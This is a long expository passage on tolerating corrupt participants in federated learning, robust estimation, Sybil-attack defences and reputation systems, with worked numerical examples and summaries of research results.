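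G covers differences that remain even at the best solution, where the average honest gradient is zero. B measures how fast the differences grow away from it. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The breakdown point is therefore one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2.

The formula reflects a tie between an honest group and a corrupt group of the same size. Suppose 20 honest clients push a parameter up, 80 honest clients barely move it, and 20 corrupt clients push it down as hard as the first group pushes it up. The average honest push is one fifth of a full push. Its square is 0.04, and the variance of the honest pushes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, four times as large, so B = 2. The corrupt clients are only 20 of the 120, but the server receives 20 pushes up, 20 pushes down and 80 near zero, so it can't distinguish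 the honest small group from the corrupt one. With 40 clients in each of the three groups, B is 1 and the corrupt share is one third.

Allouah and colleagues' proof uses the same three groups. As the middle group gets closer to complete indifference, the solutions that are best for the other two groups can move further apart without breaking the condition on G and B, so the error has no limit.

Training can succeed below this breakdown point because the combined update only needs to point in roughly the right direction. If G is zero, the squared error of the update is at most κB² times the squared length of the honest average. When κB² is below 1, the error is shorter than the honest average, so the update still reduces the honest clients' loss. Substituting the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), gives fB² < n − 2f, which rearranges to the breakdown condition f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Known rules have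 a higher κ, so their guarantees hold only up to a smaller f/n.

If G is not zero, some error remains even below the breakdown point. It is at least proportional to

G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

With 100 clients and B = 1, the fraction is 0.5 when 20 clients are corrupt and 3 when 30 are, so ten more corrupt clients increase the unavoidable error sixfold.

Allouah and colleagues also tested digit recognition with ten honest clients, each holding examples of only one digit, and between one and nine corrupt clients, which sent their gradients with the sign reversed. Four robust rules, all combined with nearest neighbour mixing, failed once the corrupt share passed about one quarter, although the older theory allowed for any share below one half.

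In a reputation system, B matters most when few witnesses can answer the question. Suppose a truster wants to know whether a seller honours refunds. Of 120 customers, 80 never asked for a refund, 20 asked and were refused, and 20 are friends of the seller who falsely claim that it paid promptly. The liars make up a sixth of all the witnesses but half of those who report on refunds.

### What newer results change

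Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median date from 2017 and 2018. Bucketing and nearest neighbour mixing were the main fixes that followed. Researchers have since found that the limits of robust aggregation depend heavily on why honest clients disagree.

Some differences are just sampling noise. With little data, even clients that face the same problem calculate different gradients. Yin and colleagues had already shown that if all n clients draw m examples each from the same source, the trimmed mean has an error of order

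ε/√m + 1/√(nm),

which no method can improve on by more than a constant or logarithmic factor when the model's error has a single, well-defined minimum. More data per client reduces both terms, just as more orders per witness leave less room for lies about a seller who treats everyone alike.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, extend this idea to clients with different underlying patterns. They find that in regression, which predicts a number from other numbers, B² shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. The breakdown point is still 1/(2 + B²) for a given B, but clients can reduce B, so with enough examples a suitable rule can tolerate any corrupt share below one half. The error from real differences between honest clients remains, however much data they collect.

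Karimireddy and colleagues show that this remaining error can disappear if the same parameters minimize every honest client's error, which is common for very large models. Training can then converge to the best solution when the corrupt share is small enough. The honest gradients all shrink towards zero near the end of training, so an attack increasingly stands out.

Other methods don't require clients to agree on everything. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), Toso and colleagues let clients train a shared part of the model while each keeps a private final part that fits its own data. If honest clients really do have the shared part in common, their lasting differences no longer add to the error. Erbani and colleagues address clients with different categories of data, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each client weights its examples to match a common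 mix of categories, which makes honest gradients more alike.

The lower limit still holds for a single model and clients with lasting differences. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) proves that the squared gradient at the end of training must be at least of order (f/n)G². The bound is higher if the published results must not reveal whether a particular client took part. The paper's algorithm matches the bound when the model's error has a single, well-defined minimum.

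### What memory can and cannot expose

The rules so far judge each round separately, so they can miss small lies that always point the same way. Suppose an honest client's update varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 on some component, and a corrupt client always adds 0.5 to that component. In any one round, the lie is well within the normal range. Over 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the honest client's average falls to 0.1, while the corrupt client's average is still off by 0.5, or five standard deviations.

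In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that any training method without a memory of past rounds can fail to converge under attacks of this kind. Their defence is *momentum*. Each client sends a running average instead of its latest gradient:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new gradient.

With β = 0.99, the running average of each client's updates covers roughly the last 100 rounds. Honest clients' random errors mostly cancel out over that period, while a repeated lie stays the same size, so a robust rule can detect it or limit its effect. The proof assumes that there are no more corrupt clients than the rule can tolerate.

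Tracking reports over time doesn't help with lasting honest differences, because they don't average out either. After 100 rounds, a hospital with unusual patients still differs from the others as much as it did at the start, and may look more suspicious. The same is true of an overseas customer who reports slow deliveries year after year. A truster can safely treat a persistent difference in reports as evidence of lying only if it has reason to think the seller serves everyone alike.

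### The conflict between robustness and learning

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that this is a general problem. They divide robust rules into two kinds. Distance-based rules, such as MultiKrum and clipping, measure how far an update lies from a reference point. Behaviour-based rules test how well the model performs with the update, for example on the participant's own data. Both kinds accept an update if its score is below a threshold.

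Suppose a truster believes that deliveries take 4 days and accepts only reports within 2 days of that. If the true figure is 9 days, it will reject the honest reports that could correct its belief. If it widens the range to 5 days, it can learn the truth, but a liar can also mislead it by up to 5 days. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that distance-based rules must allow manipulation of the same order of magnitude as the learning they allow.

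Behaviour-based rules have a different problem. A truster with 100 orders of its own can easily judge whether a witness is accurate but has little to learn from witnesses, while a newcomer has a lot to learn but no way to judge them. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that participants who benefit most from others' updates are the worst at evaluating them. TRAVOS has the same weakness because it checks witnesses against the truster's own dealings.

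Raynal and Troncoso assume that corrupt participants can send anything, that nobody can inspect other people's data, and that participants have only limited data. They leave out methods that inspect the data directly or rely on participants to clean their own. Their standard is also demanding, because an ideal rule would measure the largest error that an update could cause on any possible input, which nobody can compute.

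Critics could object that a truster can accept a misleading update without being misled by it. If one witness in 100 is corrupt and its report is 5 days off, a plain average moves by only 0.05 days. In the bounds of Karimireddy and Allouah and their colleagues, the unavoidable error also shrinks with the corrupt share. Critics could add that a truster may have some trusted data, though not enough to do without witnesses. Both objections limit how much harm follows from the conflict, but neither removes it. The harm can be large when many witnesses are corrupt and honest ones differ widely.

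### Strict filters and unusual witnesses

The truster has to choose between an honest average of 2 days, if the 20 reports of slow delivery are lies, and one of 4 days, if they are true and 20 of the other witnesses are lying.

| Policy | Answer | Error if the slow reports are lies | Error if they are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the slow reports | 2 days | 0 | 2 |
| Split the difference | 3 days | 1 | 1 |
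| Count every report equally | 3.6 days | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A strict filter gives the right answer if the outliers are lying, but it ignores overseas customers if the outliers are honest. A lenient filter includes overseas customers but gives liars the same influence. Adjusting the filter reduces one error only by increasing the other, so the choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm to whoever relies on the result.

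The truster could instead ask where each witness lives and give separate answers for domestic and overseas deliveries. This avoids averaging different experiences together, but it leaves fewer reports behind each answer. If the 20 slow reports are lies from people who claim to live overseas, the domestic answer is safe, but every report behind the overseas answer is false.

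## When the share of liars is unknown

The truster judging 20 reports of slow delivery knew that exactly 20 of its 100 witnesses were corrupt. Real trusters seldom know how many witnesses are corrupt, but most of the methods so far require that number. The trimmed mean uses it to decide how many reports to drop, Krum uses it to compute scores, and the interval for good/bad reports depends on it through ε.

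The truster can estimate the seller's quality almost as well without knowing ε, the share of liars. But it may also want a *confidence interval*, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%, whatever the liars do. Not knowing ε makes this interval much wider, and adding witnesses hardly narrows it.

### Estimating without ε

The median needs no setting at all. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a bound on its error when honest reports follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With 95% probability, the error is at most about

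2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε),

provided that n is large and ε is small. With 10,000 witnesses, this comes to 0.035 if everyone is honest and 0.16 if 5% lie. The truster gets the smaller error when there are fewer liars, without having to know that there are fewer.

Some robust aggregation methods require an assumed share of liars, β. If the true share is at most β, they guarantee an error of at most E(β), which grows with β. If the true share is higher, they guarantee nothing. Setting β at 0.4 protects against up to 40% liars but gives a poor estimate, while setting it at 0.05 may give nonsense if more than 5% of witnesses lie. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows how to avoid this choice by running the method with several values of β and comparing the answers.

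Suppose a method estimates delivery times with a guaranteed error of 10β days, and the truster runs it four times:

| Assumed share β | Estimate | Guaranteed error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5 days | 4 days | 1.5 to 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 days | 2 days | 2.6 to 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 days | 1 day | 3.2 to 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 days | 0.5 days | 1.7 to 2.7 |

The guarantee holds whenever β is at least ε, so the true figure lies in every range from β = ε upwards. The first three ranges all include 3.2 to 5.2 days, but the fourth doesn't overlap the third, so more than 5% of the witnesses must be lying. The truster picks the smallest β whose range shares a point with the ranges for all larger β, here 0.1, and returns any point they all share, such as 4.2 days.

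The ranges from β = ε upwards all contain the truth, so they share a point, and the truster therefore picks a β no larger than ε. The returned point then also lies in the range for β = ε. Both it and the truth are within E(ε) of that range's centre, so they are at most 2E(ε) apart, which is twice the error the method would have guaranteed if ε were known.

The true share usually falls between two of the values the truster tries. Jain and colleagues suggest dividing each value by 1.1 to get the next, which adds about a tenth to the error. Going from 0.5 down to 0.005 then takes about 50 runs. They also prove that no rule based on these outputs alone can guarantee a factor below 2. For long reports, where finding a shared point may be hard, a variant that only compares pairs of estimates guarantees a factor of 3.

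The method still requires the true share to be below the breakdown point, and the truster must know E(β), which usually depends on how much honest reports vary. Jain and colleagues show that the problem can be impossible when the truster knows neither the share of liars nor how much honest reports vary. Suppose 90% of witnesses report 0 and 10% report 21. If honest witnesses always agree, the 10% are lying and the answer is 0. If nobody is lying, the honest average is 2.1. The usual guarantee for this problem is an error proportional to σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of honest reports and ε is the share of liars. Since σ is zero in the first case and ε is zero in the second, the guarantee would require the truster to answer exactly 0 in one case and exactly 2.1 in the other, given the same reports.

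Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested what happens when a user assumes the wrong share of corrupted data. They corrupted 20% of their simulated data and set the assumed share anywhere from 1% to 46%. Most methods performed almost identically across that range. Some of the best remove outlying points along the directions in which the data vary most, and stop when the remaining data vary no more than clean data would. A wrong setting only changes how many steps they take to meet that condition. One of these filters did worse with settings below 20% when Anderson and Phillips made it stop early, and so did a method based on gradient descent.

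The coordinate-wise trimmed mean has no such stopping test and drops whatever share the user specifies. On two of the four kinds of data, its error grew as that share was raised, until it was less accurate than a plain average. So the filters that work without ε are the ones that are given how much honest data should vary, as Jain and colleagues' example would suggest. When Anderson and Phillips had to estimate that variation from real image data, one of these filters failed badly, though another nearly matched the average of the uncorrupted images.

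### Why the margin of error is harder

In the delivery example, the truster has an estimate of 4.2 days, with an error guaranteed to be at most 20ε days. The truster knows that ε is above 0.05 but not whether it is 0.1 or 0.4, so the limit on the error could be 2 days or 8.

Cho and colleagues show how serious this is with an example in which 90% of a long list of reports are "good" and 10% are "bad". Perhaps nobody is lying and one order in ten goes wrong, or perhaps no order ever goes wrong and the bad reports come from friends of a rival. If the truster can't rule out either explanation, its interval for the failure rate must include both 0 and 0.1, so it is at least 0.1 wide however many reports there are, even if every witness is honest. With 10,000 reports that it knew were all honest, the truster could estimate the failure rate to within about 0.006 on either side.

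The problem is much smaller for sellers who almost never or almost always fail. If all the reports are "good" and the truster knows that fewer than half the witnesses lie, then more than half of the reports come from honest witnesses who had no bad orders. Cho and colleagues prove that the interval then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. More generally, if at most half the witnesses lie, the true failure rate is at most about twice the share of complaints. A seller with 1% complaints has a failure rate between 0 and 2%. A rival can widen this range by adding complaints, since each one raises the upper end.

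### Hiding a lie in a bell curve

Numerical reports leave liars less room than good/bad reports do. For bell-shaped reports with a standard deviation of 1, the shortest possible interval when the truster knows ε has a width of order 1/√n + ε. Luo and Gao prove that if the truster knows only that ε is at most 5%, the width is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

For 10,000 witnesses, leaving out the constant factors, the two expressions give:

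| True share of liars | Truster knows ε | Truster knows only that ε ≤ 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.91 |

In the first row, all the witnesses are honest, but the truster can't be sure of it. If it knew they were honest, it could halve the width by asking four times as many witnesses. Because it doesn't know, it has to raise the number of witnesses to the fourth power, from 10,000 to 10¹⁶.

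The logarithm comes from the far ends of the bell curve. Suppose the true value is r standard deviations higher than it appears, and liars are hiding the difference. At x standard deviations above the apparent centre, honest reports are then about e^(rx) times as common as they would be if that centre were correct. The liars can't remove these extra reports, only add their own elsewhere. With 5% of the reports, they can hide a ratio of at most 20/19, so the excess starts to show once rx is about 0.05. But the highest of n honest reports is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the centre, which is 4.3 for 10,000 reports. The truster can therefore notice only shifts that are large compared with 1/√(log n).

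Other shapes are worse for the truster. In the *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, the corresponding ratio never exceeds e^r, however far out the truster looks. A 5% share of liars can then make a shift of up to 0.05 undetectable, no matter how many reports the truster collects. Luo and Gao conclude that for such data the interval never shrinks to zero, even with unlimited honest reports. Delivery times and prices often have fat tails, and a truster who assumes a bell curve for them will be overconfident.

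Luo and Gao also construct an interval that achieves the best possible rate without using ε. For 10,000 honest reports and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 0.6 on either side. A truster who assumes the worst case of 5% liars and uses the bound for the median gets a margin of 0.16. The adaptive interval becomes narrower than the 5% interval only with more than 10⁴⁰ honest reports. In a reputation system, a truster who is confident that liars make up at most 5% should therefore use the margin for 5%, although at 10,000 reports it is eight times the textbook margin of 0.02 for reports known to be honest.

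More orders per witness help here too. If each witness reports on m orders, Cho and colleagues find that the width is of order

√(q(1 − q)/m) × (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/m

for a seller whose success rate q is not close to 0 or 1. With q = 0.9, 10,000 honest witnesses and 100 orders each, this is about 0.02, compared with at least 0.1 when each witness has placed one order.

### Longer reports, weaker liars and networks

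*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to reports with d components. The truster now wants a region that contains the true values of all d components, and the smallest possible diameter of that region is of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). With a million honest witnesses and 100 components, this is again 0.33, compared with 0.01 if the truster knew the witnesses were honest.

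Longer reports also make the region hard to compute. The best construction takes far too long because it applies Luo and Gao's interval in every possible direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of algorithms that use the reports only through averages, a region of diameter 1/√k requires a number of reports or steps that grows like d raised to a power proportional to k. Halving the diameter therefore raises that number to its fourth power. Fast algorithms can still produce an estimate with the best possible accuracy without knowing ε.

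The truster can do better if it knows the liars have less freedom. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) consider corruption that happens before the measurement in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*. Suppose an electronic tag on each parcel records the delivery time with some random error. A dishonest witness can attach the tag to a parcel from a different seller, but it can't edit the reading. The false reports carry the same kind of random error as honest ones, so liars can't shape them freely to fill the gaps in the curve.

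If the truster knows the size of the random error, the interval width for honest witnesses falls to order n^(−1/4), which for 10,000 witnesses is 0.1 instead of 0.33. If it has to learn that size from the reports, the width is at least of order n^(−1/8), or 0.32, which is almost no improvement. The truster also has to decide beforehand whether to assume that the liars are restricted. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval that remains valid against unrestricted liars can't also achieve the faster rate when the liars happen to be restricted.

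In one setting, adapting to an unknown ε is impossible. Cho and colleagues consider a network in which any two honest participants have a link with probability p, while a corrupt participant decides all of its own links. A link could mean that the two dealt with each other and both were satisfied. Without knowing ε, the truster can still estimate p as accurately as in the earlier model, but its interval for p doesn't get shorter as the true share of liars falls to zero. A shorter interval would provide a test for whether the network consists of two hidden communities whose members prefer their own community, and earlier work had proved that no test can detect this when the preference is slight enough. Corrupt participants do more damage here because they affect other participants' records as well as their own.

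### Where the ceiling comes from

All of these results assume a known ceiling on ε. Luo and Gao set it at 5% in their main result, as do Diakonikolas and colleagues. Wang and colleagues allow any fixed ceiling below one half, and Cho and colleagues' interval requires a sufficiently small constant ceiling. The ceiling largely determines what the truster can conclude. If 90% of reports are "good" and the ceiling is 10%, the seller's success rate is between 0.89 and 1. With a ceiling of 50%, the lower bound drops to 0.8, and with 90% it drops to zero.

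The reports can no more supply the ceiling than they can prove an honest majority, so it has to rest on how people become witnesses. If identities are free, there is nothing to base it on. An attacker facing h honest witnesses can reach any share ε by creating

hε/(1 − ε)

accounts. Against 1,000 honest witnesses, 53 fake accounts are enough to break a 5% ceiling, 1,000 make up half of the total, and 9,000 make up 90%.

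In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur gave the name *Sybil attack* to one party posing as many. Someone who knows other participants only through messages can't tell whether two names belong to two people, because one computer can send messages under any number of names. *SybilLimit*, a paper by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, summarises Douceur's result as showing that nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without special assumptions. A central authority can prevent them by checking that each account belongs to a real person or by charging a fee, but all the users must trust that authority. Restricting internet addresses or setting puzzles to keep out automated accounts gives limited protection, because attackers can steal addresses and repost the puzzles on their own website, where unsuspecting visitors solve them. Watching how accounts behave isn't enough either, since fake accounts can behave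 well until the attack.

### What a social network can limit

SybilLimit relies on trusting relationships with honest people, which are harder to fake than accounts. It assumes a social network in which each link represents real trust between two people. An attacker can create a million identities and link them to one another, but to link one to an honest person, the attacker must persuade that person. Yu and colleagues call the links between fake identities and honest people *attack edges*. If the attacker has many identities and few attack edges, the network has a bottleneck, because only a few links connect the large group of fake identities to the rest.

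The protocol detects the bottleneck with *random routes*. Each participant randomly pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one and keeps the pairings fixed, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction merge and stay together. In SybilGuard, SybilLimit's predecessor, an honest participant accepts a stranger if their routes meet and the stranger has registered at the meeting point. Honest routes spread across the network and usually meet. Routes from the fake identities can reach the honest part only across attack edges, where they merge, so the number of fake identities accepted depends on the number of attack edges, not on how many the attacker invents.

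In a simulated network of a million honest participants, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 fake identities per attack edge (a trust relationship between an honest participant and the attacker), while SybilLimit accepted about ten. To outnumber the honest participants, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges under SybilLimit, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues prove that no protocol of this type can do much better than SybilLimit. Any such protocol must accept at least a constant number of fake identities per attack edge, and SybilLimit accepts a number proportional to log n, where n is the number of honest participants.

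With these figures, a limit on attack edges gives an upper bound on ε. At ten fake identities per edge, 5,000 edges let in about 50,000 fakes, which is 4.8% of all accepted participants. With 50,000 edges, the share is one third. The truster doesn't know the number of attack edges either, but that number is easier to reason about because each edge takes the attacker some effort.

The ceiling is useful against a few attackers with many accounts but does little against many real people who lie. If 50,000 of the million participants are real people who sell false reviews and each has 20 honest friends, the network has a million attack edges, far more than the protocol can handle. The guarantee also depends on the honest part of the network having no bottlenecks, so that where a random walk ends soon becomes nearly independent of where it started. Yu and colleagues tested this on three real networks,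 from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough. In a network with isolated honest communities, the protocol could misclassify one of them as a group of fakes.

### Limiting what fake identities gain

Another approach limits the combined influence of fake identities rather than their number. A weighted median is safe while corrupt witnesses hold less than half of the weight, so a thousand fake accounts do no harm if their combined weight is almost zero.

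Whether a reputation system can achieve this depends on how it counts the attacker's own work. In 2011 Sven Seuken and David Parkes proved that when participants earn reputation by working for one another, any scoring rule with three reasonable properties lets an attacker with fake identities obtain unlimited work without doing any in return. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues object that the attacker must first do some real work for an honest participant before anyone takes its fake identities' reports seriously. Once that work is counted, the impossibility result no longer holds, and they set out requirements under which the attacker's gain stays within a fixed multiple of the work it does.

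Many scoring rules don't meet that standard. One common rule, MaxFlow, caps each participant's score at the amount of work that can be traced from it back to the truster. The rule checks identities one at a time, so an attacker who has done some real work can attach 100 fake identities to its main account and each will receive the same score. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) adds adjustable reductions to such rules so that the total gain stays bounded however many identities the attacker creates. In tests on more than 150 weeks of interactions in MakerDAO, an online organisation that its members run jointly, two of the reductions gave strong protection. A third, which works by time period and is already used in other systems, increased the attacker's gain.

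Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that a reputation system can't fully resist Sybil attacks if it counts every kind of contribution and relies on no trusted party. As a compromise, they limit how much attackers can gain, but stronger reductions in reputation also make honest participants' reputations less informative. The most weight attackers can hold then depends on how much real work they are willing to do. DSybil, another defence against fake identities, bases an identity's influence on how its past recommendations turned out.

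### Reputation in place of a preset number

Groups without a central site have the same difficulty, because many of their methods need f. In approximate agreement, for example, each participant drops the f highest and f lowest values. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (Huang, Liu and Shi, 2026) replaces f with reputations that participants build over time.

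In each round, a participant takes the coordinate-wise median of its neighbours' values and measures how far each neighbour is from it. It multiplies each neighbour's running total by a memory factor λ between 0 and 1, then adds the new distance. It then turns the totals into weights that add up to one. Neighbours with small totals get similar weights, and a neighbour whose total is far above the others gets exactly zero. Finally, the participant moves part of the way towards the weighted average.

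Nobody has to specify f, but the proofs still assume that more than half of every honest participant's neighbours are honest. Without an honest majority, the median could come from a dishonest neighbour, and the honest neighbours would then lose their weight.

The method is also sure to exclude only certain liars. Suppose the honest participants' values are converging, and a liar always stays at least a distance γ from their average. Huang and colleagues prove that its weight eventually becomes and remains zero if

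γ > (1 − λ)/(ηd),

where η sets how strictly the method punishes distance and d is the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest participant has. With λ = 0.8 and η = 0.001, which they used in one experiment, and ten honest neighbours, the threshold is 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. A longer memory lowers the threshold because small deviations add up, but it also makes the other condition for stability harder to meet. For liars who do not keep their distance, the proof shows only that the honest participants end up within a bounded distance of one another.

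In an experiment with 50 honest participants and ten liars who never changed their values, the method did about as well as four alternatives. On a small physical network, some liars sent random values, while others repeated each neighbour's own value back to it and added 100 to one component every tenth round. The method gave these liars zero weight and converged. Two of the alternatives diverged because they allowed for only one liar among each participant's neighbours, and one participant had two. A third diverged because it compared neighbours with the participant's own value, which the liars were copying.

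None of these liars aimed for the threshold, but a rough calculation shows what one that did could achieve. Suppose every honest participant has ten honest neighbours and one corrupt neighbour, and all the honest values are equal. The liar always reports 10 more than the current honest value, half the threshold. Its running total settles at 50, which gives it a weight of about 4.5%, half an honest neighbour's normal weight. If participants move 30% of the way towards the weighted average, the honest value rises by about 0.14 per round. After 100 rounds it has risen by about 14, and the honest participants still agree perfectly.

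## Liar majorities that do not coordinate, or lie in a known way

The limit of one half comes from liars who agree on a false account and repeat it as consistently as honest witnesses report the truth. Many liars are less organised. If they act alone, or lie in a pattern the truster has worked out, the truster can learn something even when most witnesses lie.

### Measuring what a report gives away

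Wang and colleagues, in their 2015 paper on worst-case lying, model a witness as a noisy channel whose input is what the witness saw and whose output is a report. The less the report depends on what the witness saw, the less any truster can learn from it.

Information theory measures this in bits. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice between six equally likely answers has 2.58 bits, and something the truster already knows has none. Let O be what the witness observed and R its report. H(O | R) is the average entropy of O that remains once the truster has heard R. The *information leakage* is the difference:

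H(O) − H(O | R).

An honest witness answering a question with six equally likely answers leaks all 2.58 bits, while a witness whose report does not depend on what it saw leaks none. A witness who always swaps "good" and "bad" leaks as much as an honest one, because a truster who knows about the swap can undo it.

In the model, a witness is honest with probability α. Otherwise it is a liar that reports answer j with probability a(i, j) after seeing answer i. The liars choose this table of probabilities to reveal as little information as possible. The truster knows both α and the table.

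### Why the threshold is one in k

Suppose a seller ships from one of six countries, all equally likely, and customers can see the true country on the parcel. Their reports of the country are worthless if each answer is equally common whatever the true country is.

If the seller ships from Brazil, honest witnesses alone make "Brazil" come up with a probability of at least α. For the reports to be worthless, "Brazil" must come up at least as often when the seller ships from anywhere else. The same goes for the other five answers. The six probabilities add up to 1, so 6α can't be more than 1. With k possible reports, liars can therefore make the reports worthless only if

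α ≤ 1/k.

Liars can make the reports uninformative by making every answer equally common whenever the honest fraction α is at most 1/k, where k is the number of possible answers. This threshold is one half for good/bad reports and one sixth for the six countries, so in the country example the reports still carry some information when 80% of witnesses are liars. Wang and colleagues prove this for witnesses who report how many of their orders went well, where a witness with five orders has six possible reports, from 0 to 5.

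Above the threshold, the liars leak least in a single report by choosing evenly among the false answers and never telling the truth. The leakage is then

log₂ k + α log₂ α + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/(k − 1)).

| Honest share | Leakage with 2 possible reports | Leakage with 6 possible reports |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0.42 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 1.40 bits |
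| 100% | 1 bit | 2.58 bits |

These amounts are small when most witnesses lie, but they add up across witnesses. With 1,000 witnesses, 20% of them honest, the true country gets about 200 votes and each false one about 160.

### Why liars must sometimes tell the truth

Liars who never tell the truth can become so numerous that their votes reveal it, so having fewer honest witnesses does not always make the truth easier to hide. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 witnesses are honest and the 900 liars spread their votes evenly over the five false countries. Each false country gets 180 votes and the true one gets 100, so the truster can pick the least popular answer. To even out the totals at about 167, some 67 of the liars have to tell the truth.

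Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a game played with one ace, one king and one queen. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If she knows that Bob always lies and he says "queen", she can tell that he has the ace.

Liars may care more about hiding how good the seller is than what they saw. Wang and colleagues prove that both kinds of leakage reach zero at the same threshold, but above it the best lies differ. For a witness with two orders and an honest share of two thirds, spreading the lies evenly leaks 0.22 bits about the seller's success rate, while a table of lying probabilities that the researchers found by computer search leaks 0.19 bits. Under this table, a liar who saw two failures claims two successes 71% of the time and one success 29% of the time.

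### How this fits with the limit of one half

The two-worlds argument showed that no rule based on testimony can guarantee the right answer once half the witnesses lie. The 1/k threshold applies to the weaker goal of learning anything at all.

The gap between the two appears when liars make the truth indistinguishable from only some of the other answers. Suppose the honest share is 20%, and the liars agree in advance to treat Brazil, Chile and Peru as a group. If the seller ships from any of the three, they choose their reports so that each of the three gets a third of the votes. With 1,000 witnesses and a seller in Brazil, 133 liars say "Brazil" and the rest split evenly between "Chile" and "Peru". The truster learns that the seller isn't in the other three countries, but it can't tell Brazil from Chile or Peru however many witnesses it asks. Liars can make any m answers indistinguishable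 in this way when α is at most 1/m, which gives the threshold of one half again for m = 2.

The liars in this example reveal more information per report than liars who spread their answers evenly, but a truster with many reports learns less from them. The method that Wang and colleagues identify as the worst case is worst for a single report.

The truster's knowledge of the liars' method matters just as much. Suppose 80 of 100 witnesses say "Chile" whatever they saw, and the 20 honest ones say "Brazil". A truster who knows how the liars behave ignores "Chile" and gets the right answer. A truster who assumes the liars scatter their answers thinks each witness is 1.25 times as likely to name the right country as any particular wrong one (0.2 against 0.16). Chile has 60 more votes than Brazil, so this truster favors Chile by over 600,000 to 1.

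It also needs to know α, because α determines whether the most common or the least common answer is likely to be true. Wang and colleagues leave estimating α to existing trust models.

### Honest witnesses with different standards

All the honest witnesses so far would give the same answer about the same parcel. Wang, Muller and colleagues, in *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, allow for honest people who see the same thing and rate it differently. Suppose a truster would call a hotel poor, fair or good, and honest guests rate it as follows:

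| Truster's own verdict would be | Guest says "poor" | Guest says "fair" | Guest says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Fair | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Good | 25% | 5% | 70% |

The same argument applies with smaller numbers. For the reports to be worthless, "poor" must always come up with probability at least 0.7α, "fair" with at least 0.4α and "good" with at least 0.7α. These add up to 1.8α, so the liars succeed whenever α is at most about 0.56. They need to be only 45% of the guests, compared with 67% if honest guests all agreed with the truster. So when honest guests differ, liars can make the reports worthless without being a majority.

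Asking guests to rate cleanliness and location separately doesn't necessarily help, because they may still have different standards for each. Grouping witnesses by their past behaviour does help on average. If a group's reports carry no information, the truster loses nothing by ignoring them, but a truster who underestimates a group's honest share may throw away useful reports. Wang (2017), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Trust Systems*, found that finer groups are better, up to the extreme of tracking every witness separately.

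### Testing TRAVOS, BLADE and MET

Wang and colleagues turned their analysis into a method called induced trust computation. It assumes that liars use the least informative strategy and calculates what each report then implies about the seller.

Suppose a witness with three orders reports that all three went badly, and the truster knows that the witness is honest with probability 0.3. If the report is honest, the best estimate of the seller's success rate is 0.2. If the witness is lying, it saw one, two or three successes, and the best estimate is 0.6. The combined estimate is

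0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48,

barely below the 0.5 that stands for knowing nothing. TRAVOS pulls a rating towards 0.5 in proportion to the witness's unreliability, which gives 0.41. It treats a lie as noise, but a report from a liar who never tells the truth is evidence against what it says.

The experiments compared the method with TRAVOS, BLADE and MET, a later model that uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which witnesses to trust. In each run, a computer drew a seller's success rate at random, simulated a witness with three or ten orders, and gave the witness's report to every model. The researchers scored the resulting beliefs by cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability density that the model gave to the true rate. Lower scores are better, and a truster who ignores the witness scores 0.

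In the first experiment, every model was given the true value of α, and the liars used their worst-case strategies. The reports are worthless when α is at most 1/4 with three orders, or at most 1/11 with ten. In that range, the new method ignored the reports and scored 0, while any model that used them did worse than a truster who asked nobody. Above the threshold, the new method beat all three rivals. TRAVOS and MET scored worse as α rose from zero and improved only later, because they overinterpreted reports from mostly dishonest witnesses. Near α = 1, both gave the same answers as the new method. BLADE also overinterpreted the reports, but by an amount that didn't depend on α.

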